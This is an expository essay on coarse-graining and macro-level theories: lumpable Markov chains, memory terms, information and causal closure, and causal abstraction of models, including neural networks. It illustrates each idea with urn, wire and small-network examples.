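When only ball 1 moves and all sixteen arrangements are equally likely, both sides equal about 0.78 bits, because the macro history reveals everything relevant about the microstate. The machine with a light and a hidden coin is at the other extreme. Its light is on two thirds of the time, and when it is on, the coin determines whether it goes off next, so the flow is 2/3 of a bit. The memory is zero because past flashes carry no information about the current toss, so an observer could watch the light forever without finding any sign that a better prediction was possible.

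For the urns with a biased draw, the flow is about 0.07 bits per step when the person picks ball 1 with probability 0.5, and about 0.001 bits when the probability is 0.28. The second urn's count can therefore have at most about 0.001 bits of memory, and an observer would need a very long record to detect it.

Atay and colleagues computed these quantities for a model of 100 voters in two communities of 50. At each step one voter looks at another and usually copies that voter's opinion, but occasionally adopts the opposite one. Links between the communities are weaker than links within them, so the total number of voters holding an opinion is not an exact macrostate, but the pair of totals, one per community, is. This let them use an exact chain with 51 × 51 = 2,601 states instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Both the information flow and the memory were zero when all links were equally strong, and nonzero otherwise.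 The flow was larger than the memory computed from one or two past steps, as the inequality requires. Atay and colleagues left open whether an infinitely long history would make them equal.

Coarse-graining normally produces memory of this kind. Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, points out that, for any given map, the exactly lumpable Markov chains form a null set, so a chain with randomly chosen transition probabilities has zero probability of being one of them. A coarse-grained chain usually has fewer states but depends on more of its past. However, real systems are not drawn at random from all possible chains, and a symmetry can make a system exactly lumpable.

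Faccin, Schaub and Delvenne (2017), in *Entrograms and coarse graining of dynamics on complex networks*, suggest measuring how far a description is from being Markov. They compute the uncertainty about the next macrostate given one past macrostate, then two, and so on. If including earlier macrostates doesn't reduce the uncertainty further, the description is Markov. Otherwise, the sizes of the further reductions show how far back the memory reaches.

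### An exact macro equation with memory

Physicists have a general way to write down what the missing detail does, named after Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig. The idea is easiest to see with one visible number a and one hidden number b:

aₜ₊₁ = 0.99aₜ + 0.1bₜ
bₜ₊₁ = s·bₜ − 0.05aₜ

The map Φ keeps a and drops b. To get an equation for a alone, solve the second line for bₜ and put the result in the first:

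aₜ₊₁ = 0.99aₜ − 0.005(aₜ₋₁ + s·aₜ₋₂ + s²·aₜ₋₃ + …) + 0.1sᵗ·b₀,

where the sum in brackets goes back to a₀. There is no approximation in this. The first term is direct and uses only the present macrostate. The second is a memory term. Past values of a influenced b, and b now influences a. The third depends on where b started, which a macro observer doesn't know, so it acts as noise.

Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, derive the same three terms for nonlinear systems in continuous time. They first replace the nonlinear equations with an equivalent linear one, which describes how any function of the system's state changes. They then split each rate of change into two parts: its average given the starting values of the visible variables, and whatever is left over. The average gives the direct term. A standard identity splits the remainder into a part that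 evolves on its own, outside the reach of the visible variables, and a part that feeds back into them. For a visible variable y, the result has the form

dy/dt = R(y(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(y(t − s), s) ds + N(t).

Here R is the direct term, the integral over past values is the memory, and N is the noise. The initial microstate completely determines N, so N isn't random in itself. The memory and the noise are related because K depends on how strongly the noise at one time correlates with the noise at another. This relation is partly visible in the two-number example, where powers of s control how fast both terms fade.

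Chorin and Stinis give an intuitive example in which someone tracks three balls on a crowded billiard table. The second ball hits the seventh, which nobody is tracking, and the seventh later hits the third. The third ball's motion then depends on where the second was some time ago. A description that omits the seventh ball has to account for this dependence in some other way.

Chorin and Stinis also test an equation that keeps only an averaged direct term. They use a pair of coupled oscillators, with the starting state of one known and that of the other drawn at random. The true average motion of the first oscillator dies away, because its known starting state matters less and less. The averaged equation tracks this well at first, and better than an equation that sets the hidden variables to zero, but it later fails because its solution oscillates forever. Chorin and Stinis say this casts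 serious doubt on similar averaging methods that engineers use for turbulence, except in special cases.

The exact equation alone doesn't make the problem easier, because working out K means solving for the hidden variables. It helps when there is a good reason to simplify the memory, usually that the hidden variables change much faster than the visible ones.

In the two-number example, let s = 0.5. The memory weights then halve at each step back, while a changes by only about 2 per cent per step, so the past values of a that carry much weight are almost equal to aₜ. The weights add up to about 2, which makes the memory term roughly −0.01aₜ and simplifies the equation to aₜ₊₁ ≈ 0.98aₜ. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, both this rule and the full calculation give 0.36 after 50 steps. Dropping b leaves aₜ₊₁ = 0.99aₜ, which gives 0.61. So even when the memory is short, the modeller has to adjust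 the direct term to account for it.

Now let s = 0.98, so that the influence of b's past values fades as slowly as a changes. In the full calculation, a falls below zero at step 23. No rule that multiplies a by a fixed number at each step can reproduce this, since a positive multiplier never changes the sign and a negative one changes it at every step.

A separation between fast and slow time scales justifies many familiar macro theories. Faccin and colleagues describe a version that Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out for networks made of dense clusters. A random walker mixes quickly inside a cluster and only occasionally leaves for another. By the time it leaves, its position depends very little on where it entered, so its earlier path adds little to a prediction of where it will go next. Replacing each cluster with a single node therefore gives a smaller Markov chain that predicts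 the chance of finding the walker in each cluster, with an error that stays small at all later times.

Chorin and Stinis object to people assuming short memory without checking, which they call astonishing because Alder and Wainwright had demonstrated long memory in a typical physical system nearly forty years earlier. The length of the memory also depends on the map. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of unstable waves, Chorin and Stinis report that the memory of a reduced model changes dramatically depending on whether it includes all the unstable modes. An earlier paper, *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction*, applies the method to a four-variable system whose visible and hidden variables have exactly the same time scale. That system has no fast part to average away, so the memory has to stay in the equation.

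When memory is long, past observations can improve a forecast. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) argues that, in partially observed systems, even the best forecast from the present observation alone has an unavoidable spread, but some of that spread comes from memory terms that a model with access to past observations can capture. Even when memory is short, the macro theory is only approximate. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility from Inaccessible Endogenous Quantum Histories* (2026) distinguishes rapidly fading memory, which is enough for a Markov approximation, from exact autonomy, which requires closure for every relevant state and time interval.

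### When the number of parts grows

The closure error can also vanish because the system is large. Suppose there are N balls, and at each step every ball independently changes urn with probability 0.1. Let y be the fraction of balls in the first urn. On average, 90 per cent of the balls in the first urn stay and 10 per cent of the rest join them, so the expected next fraction is

F(y) = 0.9y + 0.1(1 − y) = 0.1 + 0.8y.

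The actual fraction differs from this by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3/√N, which is 0.03 for a hundred balls and 0.0003 for a million. In a gas with 10²⁴ molecules, the deviation would be far too small to measure. F also multiplies distances by 0.8, so the average gap between the actual and predicted fractions after any number of steps is at most five times the average one-step error. When N is large, a random micro theory therefore gives a practically deterministic macro theory.

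Atay and colleagues state the general idea as a sequence of squares, one for each system size, whose closure errors may all be nonzero but tend to zero as the system grows. They then show that growth alone doesn't guarantee this, using a model of biological neurons in which each cell's voltage depends on a weighted sum of signals from the others, and each signal is a nonlinear function of the sender's voltage.

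An equation for the average voltage that applies the nonlinear function to the average is generally inexact, because averaging the inputs first gives a different result from averaging the outputs. For example, if the function replaces negative numbers with zero, inputs of −1 and 3 give outputs of 0 and 3, which average 1.5, but the average input is 1, which gives an output of 1. The equation is exact if all the cells have the same voltage and fairly accurate if their voltages are nearly equal.

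Whether the simple equation for the average voltage holds in a large network depends on how much the connection weights vary. Each cell adds up about N signals. If the weights differ from their mean by amounts of order 1/N, the differences largely cancel in the sum, all the voltages follow the same path, and the simple equation is correct in the limit of large N. If they differ by amounts of order 1/√N, the sums keep varying from cell to cell however large N becomes. The correct equation then includes the size of this variation, which depends on the network's whole history, so even an infinitely large network has memory at the macro level. Atay and colleagues add that the influence of the past decays exponentially, so cutting it off after a while could give an approximate Markov rule.

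### Are leaky abstractions the exception?

An abstraction is "leaky" if the details it leaves out affect the behaviour it is supposed to predict. In February 2023 Erik Jenner published a research agenda on abstractions of computations, with neural networks as the main application. He defined an abstraction by the commuting square above, with the computer's memory as the microstate and one step of the program as E. He expected most abstractions to satisfy the condition only approximately in practice, and left that case for a later version of the framework.

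One reader thought this was the wrong order, arguing that abstractions almost always leak, so the resulting problems should be "central content of the study of abstraction" and not an extension of it. The reader guessed that a safety result that works only for exact squares would have a 20 per cent chance of being useful and would be missing 90 per cent of the work.

Jenner agreed that nearly every abstraction people use on neural networks will leak, but he was less sure how much difficulty this adds. He could imagine errors accumulating and growing very large, but many problems, such as how to find a consistent abstraction efficiently, arise even when the square is exact. If only 10 per cent of the problems appear in the exact case, and they take a similar form in the leaky one, he thought it reasonable to start with the exact case. He also wanted to look at the leaky case early, in case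 it forced a complete overhaul, and said he had begun to.

We can state Jenner's worry about errors blowing up precisely for a network. Each layer i has its own macro rule, closure error δᵢ and stretching factor Lᵢ, and later layers multiply the errors made at earlier ones. For three layers, the final gap is at most δ₁L₂L₃ + δ₂L₃ + δ₃. If the factors are below 1, conclusions from the exact case carry over with a small correction. If they are well above 1, a tiny error in the first layer can ruin the prediction, and the reader's complaint is fair. The complaint is also fair for memory and noise. Neither appears in a deterministic system when the square is exact, so we can't learn how to handle them by studying exact squares. But δ is a distance from the exact condition, so we need that condition to define it.

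Unlike the exact case, the approximate case also requires choosing how to summarize the gaps across inputs. δ is the largest gap, but Jenner suggested judging consistency over a distribution of inputs, which gives something like an average. If a macro rule is off by 1 on one input in ten thousand and perfect on the rest, its average error is 0.0001 and its δ is 1. Which measure to use depends on whether the person relying on the rule can tolerate an error on the rare input.

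## Consistency under prediction, intervention and computation

So far the consistency condition has covered only the prediction of undisturbed systems. People also use macro theories to decide what to change, and sometimes want to treat a macro theory as a program that runs without reference to the micro detail. A theory can work for one of these uses and fail for another. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause it.

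*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses computer software as its model of a macro theory that meets all three demands. When a program runs the line c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever individual electrons in the transistors are doing. A programmer can predict c from a and b, change c by changing a, and run the same program on different hardware. The paper compares two ways of predicting the macro future to find out when a natural system has a level like this.

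### Two predictors of the macro future

Any process that produces a sequence of states has causal states, which are groups of its possible pasts. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine. This is the best predictor of the process from its own past, and the smallest predictor that good, because merging two causal states would lose information about the future. Causal states always form a Markov chain, even if the original process has memory, because each one keeps all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

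The υ-machine (upsilon-machine) uses the micro past to predict only the macro future. It groups together micro pasts that give the same probabilities for every future sequence of macrostates, so it discards any micro detail that makes no difference to those probabilities.

For the four balls, with the count as the macrostate and all arrangements equally likely at the start, the machines have these numbers of states:

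| Rule for moving the balls | ε-machine of the arrangement | υ-machine of the count | ε-machine of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ball equally likely to move | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Only ball 1 moves, at every step | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Ball 1 moves with probability 1/2, each other ball with probability 1/6 | 16 | 8 | infinitely many |

With the fair draw, either predictor of the count needs only the current count. If only ball 1 moves, both also need ball 1's position, which can be worked out from the last two counts.

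With the biased draw, an observer who sees only counts usually has to guess where ball 1 is. The probability that ball 1 is in the first urn is 1/2 after the counts 0, 1 but only 3/14 after 0, 1, 2, 1. This lowers the chance that the count falls on the next draw from 1/3 to about 0.24. Each further swing up to 2 and back to 1 changes the probability again, so the best predictor needs infinitely many states, which makes it more complicated than if the observer could see which balls are in each urn.

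### Information closure and causal closure

Rosas and colleagues call a macro description causally closed if its υ-machine and its ε-machine are equivalent, meaning that each machine's state determines the other's. Then every micro difference that matters to the macro future is visible at the macro level. The count is causally closed under the first two rules in the table but not under the third.

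Information closure is a condition on forecasts. It requires that

I(macro future; micro past | macro past) = 0

for futures of every length. This is looser than the one-step version in the previous section, which compared the microstate with the current macrostate alone. Here the macro observer may use the whole macro past. When only ball 1 moves, the count therefore has information closure, although it fails the consistency condition. If the macrostates form a Markov chain, the older macrostates don't help and the two versions agree.

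Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure and information closure are equivalent. Causal closure implies information closure because equivalent machines forecast equally well. For the converse, suppose the macro past predicts the macro future as well as the micro past does. The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping of micro pasts that predicts this well, so the macro ε-machine's state must determine the υ-machine's state. The macro ε-machine is the coarsest grouping of macro pasts that predicts this well, so it can't make any distinction that the υ-machine lacks, and the two machines are equivalent.

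For the fair urn, they conclude that choosing particular balls gives no more control over future counts than setting the present count does.

### Computational closure

An ε-machine can also work as an automaton, like the controller of a vending machine. The observed states are its inputs, and each input moves it from its current causal state to a definite next one. If we coarse-grain the inputs, a single coarse input may stand for several fine ones that lead to different causal states, and the automaton is then no longer deterministic. Sometimes we can make it deterministic again by coarse-graining its causal states to match.

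A macro description is computationally closed if its causal states are a function of the micro causal states. This gives another commuting square. Building the micro ε-machine and then coarse-graining it produces the same machine as coarse-graining the process first and then building an ε-machine from the macrostates.

If Φ depends only on the current microstate, information closure implies computational closure. The micro causal states predict the entire micro future, which determines the macro future, so they determine the state of the υ-machine. Under information closure, the υ-machine is equivalent to the macro ε-machine, so the micro causal states also determine the macro causal states.

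The restriction to the current microstate matters. Suppose the micro process is a series of fair coin tosses and the macrostate is the number of tosses since the last heads. This number has information closure, but its ε-machine has many states, while the ε-machine of the tosses has only one.

The converse fails even for maps on the current microstate. Rosas and colleagues show this with a four-state Markov chain, which we can picture as a machine with a display and a hidden coin. At each step, the display copies the coin's face, and then the machine tosses the coin again. The microstates are the four combinations of display and coin face, all equally likely at the start, and Φ keeps only the display.

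From outside, the display looks like a series of independent fair tosses. Its past doesn't help predict its future, so its ε-machine has a single state. A single state is trivially a function of any other machine's states, so the display is computationally closed. But anyone who can see the coin knows what the display will show next. The υ-machine therefore has two states, one for each face of the coin, and the coin supplies a full bit of information that the display's past lacks. So the display has neither information closure nor causal closure.

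This makes computational closure a weak test on its own. It only requires the macro causal states to be compatible with the micro ones, so a macro description that predicts nothing always passes.

Lumpability distinguishes computational closure from information closure. Micro causal states form a Markov chain, so we can ask which merges of them are lumpable. Rosas and colleagues prove that weakly lumpable merges give computationally closed levels and strongly lumpable merges give levels with information closure. In the other direction, if a map on the current microstate has information closure, the causal states are strongly lumpable. The results on strong lumpability assume that the chain can get from any causal state to any other and has no fixed cycle. The fair urn violates the second assumption, since its count alternates between even and odd. In Rosas and colleagues' version, the chosen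 ball may stay where it is, which removes the alternation.

Information closure is therefore more robust, since it depends mostly on the transition probabilities, while computational closure also depends on how likely the states are. The theorem is also useful in practice, because existing algorithms for finding lumpable partitions can be applied to causal states.

Applying them to the original microstates can give a different answer. For example, the microstates of the earlier machine with a light and a hidden coin are weakly lumpable, but the light is not computationally closed. On-tails and off have identical futures, since both lead to a lit light and a fresh toss, so they are one micro causal state. That state corresponds to two macro causal states, "on" and "off".

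### The lattice of closed levels

A system can have many closed levels. Rosas and colleagues show that these levels form a lattice, which means that any two have a finest closed level coarser than both and a coarsest closed level finer than both.

In the fair urn, for instance, the count and the position of ball 1 are both closed, and neither is coarser than the other. The only closed level coarser than both is the constant map. The coarsest closed level finer than both has the eight macrostates that repaired the biased urn earlier. Ball 1's position is closed for the kind of reason Rosas gives in the work on symmetry, since swapping the urn labels for any other ball leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged.

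Some levels are nested. Suppose a random walker moves on a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, with strong links inside communities and weak links between them. If all the strong links have one weight and all the weak links another, the walker's current community is a closed level. The size of that community is also a closed level, but a coarser one, because it only distinguishes communities of 10 nodes from communities of 20.

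Counting closed levels can exaggerate how much a system is doing. Suppose each microstate includes a fresh coin toss that affects nothing else. The map that keeps only the toss is closed, because nothing predicts the next toss. Its ε-machine has only one state, as does the constant map's. Rosas and colleagues therefore prefer a second lattice, made of ε-machines, in which levels that carry out the same computation count once.

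This second lattice also distinguishes between conserved quantities that the consistency condition treats alike. Suppose each cell in a ring contains 0 or 1. Under one rule, a cell's new value is 0 if the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values is even, and 1 if it is odd. Every old value contributes to three new ones, so the parity of the total never changes. If the starting parity is random, the system stores one bit about its start, and the parity's ε-machine has two states. Under another rule, the sum includes the cell and only one neighbour. Every old value then contributes to two new ones, so the total is always even after the first step. From then on the parity is constant but stores nothing about the start, and its ε-machine has one state.

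At the other extreme, a macro level can carry out all of the computation. In a Hopfield network, the memory network from the discussion of symmetry, an overlap measures how closely the current activity matches one stored pattern. Rosas and colleagues show that the input to each neuron is a weighted sum of these overlaps. If the network stores five patterns, five overlaps determine the probabilities for every neuron's next state. This case is unusually convenient because the designer built the weights from the patterns. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating ε-machines from data is difficult for large systems in general.

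### Where the causal reading stops

Everything so far, including the definition of causal closure, uses only the probabilities of what happens next. Rosas and colleagues accept that causal states support claims about interventions only if the micro system is fully observed, or equivalently if the process's conditional probabilities still hold when someone intervenes. Otherwise, causal closure is only a best guess from the available data. Someone who records barometer readings and rain but not air pressure will find that the readings help predict rain, but can't tell from this whether moving the needle would affect the rain.

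Recording every variable may not be enough either. Suppose a switch sends a signal down two wires, and only wire 1 runs to a lamp. At each step, someone sets the switch at random, both wires take the switch's previous setting, and the lamp takes wire 1's previous value. A macro theory keeps the switch, wire 2 and the lamp, with the rule that the lamp takes wire 2's previous value.

If nobody interferes, the wires always agree. The macro rule predicts the lamp perfectly, and knowing the state of wire 1 would not improve the prediction. The macro theory therefore has information closure and, by the equivalence theorem, causal closure. But if someone cuts wire 2 while the switch is on, the macro theory wrongly predicts that the lamp will go out, when it actually stays lit.

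The consistency condition holds for every microstate that the system reaches by itself. Cutting a wire puts the system in a microstate where the wires differ, which never happens otherwise, so we could not predict what comes next from any record of the system's undisturbed behaviour. The definition has to include interventions to rule out such failures.

### Causal abstraction

A causal model has a set of variables and, for each one, an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and background conditions. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with constants. Cutting wire 2 replaces "wire 2 equals the switch" with "wire 2 equals 0" and doesn't change the lamp's equation.

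Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define when two such models agree. They use a map Φ from micro to macro outcomes and a second map ω from micro to macro interventions. Let x(i) be the micro outcome under intervention i, and y(j) the macro outcome under intervention j, in matching background conditions. The models agree if

Φ(x(i)) = y(ω(i))

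for every allowed micro intervention i. If the outcomes are random, both sides are probability distributions. This is the familiar square with interventions in place of time steps. Doing nothing normally counts as one of the interventions, so the undisturbed case is included.

The theory that the lamp follows wire 2 passes if people may touch only the switch, but fails if they may also cut wires. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples would likewise stop being exact if more interventions were allowed.

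Rubenstein and colleagues use research on heart disease to illustrate how consistency can fail. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of the disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave conflicting results. They cite the view that one component, LDL, is harmful and another, HDL, is protective. If so, two diets can raise total cholesterol equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't describe an intervention with a definite result.

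In other cases, sums and averages can give a consistent macro model. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a set of causes and a set of effects, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. The allowed interventions set all the causes, all the effects, or both. A macro model with just the average cause and the average effect is exact if every cause has the same total influence on the effects.

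Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve the way interventions build on each other. Suppose a equals 1 unless someone sets it to another value, and the macro variable is the sum a + b. Setting b to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting a to 0 as well makes it 0. At the micro level, the second intervention adds to the first, but at the macro level, setting the sum to 0 contradicts having set it to 1. They exclude such translations so that a plan someone can carry out in stages at the micro level can also be carried out in stages at the macro level.

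### Which interventions count as the same

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition accepts too much. If the background conditions never vary and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, any model is an exact transformation of any other, because Φ can send every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other. They therefore require the models to agree under all background conditions. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the objection doesn't apply to its framework, which also requires agreement independently of the probabilities.

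Beckers and Halpern also object that a modeller can choose ω separately from Φ. Suppose that a causes b in one model and the two are unrelated in another. If the only allowed interventions set a in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second, the outcomes always match. Each model then counts as a version of the other, even though only the first has a causal link.

To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive ω from Φ. A micro intervention fixes some variables, which leaves a set of microstates that agree with those settings. They apply Φ to this whole set. If the result is exactly the set of macrostates that agree with some macro setting, that setting is the corresponding macro intervention. Otherwise, the micro intervention has no macro counterpart. Two micro interventions correspond to the same macro intervention when this procedure gives the same macro setting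 for both.

In the urn example, fixing all four balls as 1100 or as 0011 gives a count of 2, so both interventions translate to "set the count to 2". Fixing ball 1 in the first urn and leaving the others free allows any count from 1 to 4. This intervention has no macro counterpart, because setting the count allows only one value and doing nothing allows all five.

The missing counterpart reflects a real limit on the macro theory. If someone glues ball 1 into the first urn, the count can never fall to 0, but the rule F still gives it a 1/4 chance of falling from 1 to 0. Moving ball 1 once and letting go is less of a problem, because the fair urn satisfies the consistency condition for all sixteen arrangements. Anyone who recounts the balls after the move can keep using F. Gluing the ball changes the micro rule E itself, and the original condition doesn't cover the changed rule.

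The procedure can also translate a micro intervention into no macro intervention. If the macro theory of the lamp keeps wire 1 and drops wire 2, cutting wire 2 leaves every macrostate possible, so it translates into no macro intervention. This is correct because the lamp doesn't change. If the theory instead keeps wire 2 and drops wire 1, cutting wire 1 also translates into no macro intervention, which is wrong because the lamp goes out.

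Beckers and Halpern give an example of a similar failure from physics. The micro variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the macro variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass at any positive value leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height can still vary, so this intervention translates to no intervention at the macro level. But when velocity and height keep their actual values, changing the mass changes both energies. The macro model can still be a valid abstraction if the allowed interventions set either all three micro variables or none of them.

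### Clusters of variables

Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every possible macro intervention has a micro counterpart and the square commutes for every micro intervention that has a translation. They expect a narrower kind, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It divides the micro variables into separate clusters, computes each macro variable from its own cluster, and may leave some micro variables out. The energy example isn't constructive, because both energies depend on the mass.

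They conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can be true only if its unstated conditions exclude them.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) adapt the definition to neural networks, where researchers can measure and set every activation exactly. They show that any constructive abstraction combines three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values of a single variable. They also allow interventions that change a quantity spread across many neurons. For example, if two neurons store two quantities in a rotated coordinate system, changing one quantity means adjusting both neurons.

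One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, p and q. Its three hidden neurons compute p − q, q − p and p + q, with negative results replaced by zero, and the output is half their sum. For inputs 1 and 5, the activations are 0, 4 and 6, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop the third neuron, whose value the inputs supply directly, and merge the other two into a single variable. They then reduce that variable so that it records only whether p is at least as large as q. The resulting macro model outputs p if it is and q otherwise.

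Geiger and colleagues present this as a constructive abstraction. It gives the right output for every pair of inputs, but not for every setting of the hidden neurons. If the inputs stay at 1 and 5 while the first two neurons are set to 3 and 0, the activations they would have for inputs 4 and 1, the answer becomes yes and the macro model predicts an output of 1. The network outputs half of 3 + 0 + 6, or 4.5. The error comes from the last merge, which discards the size of the difference between the inputs and keeps only its sign, although the network uses both. The model before that merge keeps both activations and correctly gives 4.5.

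As with undisturbed evolution, we can measure how badly the square fails. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest gap over the micro interventions, which extends the closure error δ from time steps to interventions. Geiger and colleagues allow other summaries, such as the average gap over a chosen probability distribution of interventions. Either way, the score depends on which interventions are included. For the network that finds the larger number, the output error is zero if we may change only the inputs, and at least 3.5 if we may also set the hidden neurons.

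## Why many microstates share a macrostate and the map has no inverse

Knowing which balls are in which urn is enough to work out the count, but the count alone usually isn't enough to work out which balls are where. More generally, Φ is a function, so every microstate has exactly one macrostate, but at least two different microstates, x and x′, have the same macrostate. No function G from macrostates to microstates can therefore always return the original microstate. G would have to satisfy G(Φ(x)) = x and G(Φ(x′)) = x′. But Φ(x) = Φ(x′), and a function gives only one output for each input, so G can't return both x and x′.

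In the urn, six arrangements have a count of 2. G can assign only one of them to that count, so its output is incorrect when the urn is in any of the other five.

A function can still pick a microstate from the right cell, but it may not be the true one. Let S assign the arrangements 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111 to the counts 0 to 4. Counting the balls in S(y) always gives y, so Φ(S(y)) = y. But if the true arrangement is 0011, the count is 2 and S returns 1100, which has the same count but is a different arrangement.

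The argument that the map has no inverse depends mostly on the premise that two microstates share a macrostate, and some writers build this premise into their definitions. De Haro's *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences* (2019) defines the link between two theories as a map that reaches everything in the upper theory and is not one-to-one. Liu and Zhang exclude mere renamings from the coarse-grainings that can produce emergence. Under such definitions the map has no inverse by definition, but it must still be shown that two given theories are related in this way.

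### How much detail the count loses

Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, measure what a map loses by the drop in entropy, the average uncertainty about a state. If microstate x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and the loss is

H(X) − H(Y) = H(X | Y),

the uncertainty about the microstate that remains once the macrostate is known.

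With all sixteen arrangements equally likely, H(X) is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The counts 0 to 4 have probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, which gives H(Y) ≈ 2.03 bits. The count therefore loses about 1.97 of the 4 bits on average. The loss is zero for a count of 0 or 4, 2 bits for a count of 1 or 3, and log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits for a count of 2. Someone who knows the count can guess the right arrangement with probability 5/16, compared with 1/16 without it.

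Baez and colleagues prove that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only measure that meets three requirements. Losses must add up when one map follows another. If a coin toss decides which of two maps to apply, the loss must be the weighted average of their losses. A slight change in the probabilities must change the loss only slightly. We can check the first requirement on the urn by using the earlier pair of counts, one for balls 1 and 2 and one for balls 3 and 4, as an intermediate step. Going from the arrangement to the pair loses 1 bit, and going from the pair to the total loses another 0.97 bits.

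The loss depends on the probabilities as well as on Φ. Suppose someone always fills the first urn in numerical order, so that only 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111 ever occur. The loss is then zero, because each count has only one possible arrangement. But starting from 1100, one fair draw leads to four equally likely arrangements (2 bits) and two equally likely counts (1 bit), so an observer who sees only the count loses 1 bit.

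An observer who records only the count loses more information about the system's history with every step. Each fair draw adds 2 bits to the history of the arrangement but, on average, only about 0.78 bits to the history of the count, so the loss grows by about 1.22 bits per step. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, prove that for chains without a fixed cycle, the total loss either stays bounded or grows in proportion to the length of the history. It grows if two different micro paths can start at the same microstate, pass through the same sequence of macrostates, and meet again at a single microstate. In the urn, the paths 1100 → 1000 → 1100 and 1100 → 0100 → 1100 both give the counts 2, 1, 2.

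### The macro rule does not determine the micro rule either

So far we have assumed the observer knows E and wants to find x. An observer might instead know F exactly and want to find E. This separate problem also has no unique answer when cells contain several microstates.

For the urn, we can build a second micro rule with the same count dynamics. If the current count is k, we first choose whether the count falls or rises, with the usual probabilities k/4 and 1 − k/4. We then pick the next arrangement uniformly at random from the whole target cell. From 1100, this rule gives each of the eight arrangements with a count of 1 or 3 a probability of 1/8. The original rule gives four of them a probability of 1/4 and never reaches the other four, such as 0001, which would require moving three balls at once.

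The two rules are very different physically, but both give the same probability of reaching each count from every arrangement. Any record of counts therefore has the same probability under both rules, and no experiment that only counts balls can distinguish them. Any other way of dividing the probability within the target cell gives the same F, so infinitely many micro rules share it.

Deterministic rules are just as ambiguous. Suppose an observer discovers that a count of k always becomes 4 − k. Any micro rule that sends each arrangement with count k to an arrangement with count 4 − k would produce this pattern. The most obvious one moves every ball to the other urn, but there are 4⁴ × 6⁶ × 4⁴ = 3,057,647,616 such rules in total, of which 414,720 are reversible.

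Additional knowledge can narrow the candidates, sometimes to one, as when physicists already know the form of the micro rule and need only its coupling strengths. If Φ is one-to-one, Φ⁻¹ recovers the microstate and E(x) = Φ⁻¹(F(Φ(x))) recovers the micro rule.

### Why watching for longer does not help

When the consistency condition holds exactly, later macrostates never help an observer distinguish two starting microstates in the same cell. An observer who can't identify the starting microstate from the first count therefore can't identify it from a long series of counts either.

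For a deterministic rule, suppose that Φ(x) = Φ(x′). After n steps,

Φ(Eⁿ(x)) = Fⁿ(Φ(x)) = Fⁿ(Φ(x′)) = Φ(Eⁿ(x′)),

so the two runs show the same macrostates forever.

For a random rule, strong lumpability gives the same result for probabilities. Start from any x in the cell of y₀. The chance that the next macrostate is y₁ is F(y₀ → y₁), whichever x we chose. The system is then at some microstate in the cell of y₁, and the chance that y₂ comes next is F(y₁ → y₂), whichever one it is. Continuing in this way, the probability of seeing y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is

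F(y₀ → y₁) × F(y₁ → y₂) × … × F(yₙ₋₁ → yₙ).

The starting microstate appears here only through y₀. An observer who begins by thinking x twice as likely as x′ should still think so after a million further readings.

The urn with a strongly biased draw fails the condition, and its counts do give an observer information about the microstate. When the first urn holds only ball 1, the count is three times as likely to fall from 1 to 0 as when it holds only ball 2, so seeing the fall triples the odds that the start was 1000 rather than 0100. This dependence on which ball is in the urn also makes the macro rule's forecasts unreliable.

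The theorem covers only what later readings reveal about an earlier microstate. Earlier readings can sometimes help identify the present microstate. If the fair urn is changed so that the person always moves ball 1 when the first urn is empty, a count of 0 still always becomes 1, so F is unchanged and the condition still holds. But an observer who knows this rule and sees a 0 followed by a 1 knows that the arrangement is 1000. This doesn't improve any forecast of the count, since all four arrangements with a count of 1 give the same probabilities for future counts. Geiger and Temmel describe a class of chains in which the last few macrostates determine the current microstate, and a strongly lumpable chain in which no number of past macrostates is enough to determine it.

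### Recovering hidden states from past readings

Scientists often do reconstruct hidden states from a series of measurements, which may seem to contradict the argument. The two-number system from the discussion of memory shows how this is possible. Its visible number obeys aₜ₊₁ = 0.99aₜ + 0.1bₜ, so

bₜ = (aₜ₊₁ − 0.99aₜ)/0.1.

If a goes from 1 to 1.03, then b was 0.4. Two readings of a determine the whole state because b affects where a goes next, so a is not closed. If b had no influence on a, a would have a macro rule of its own and its readings would contain no information about b.

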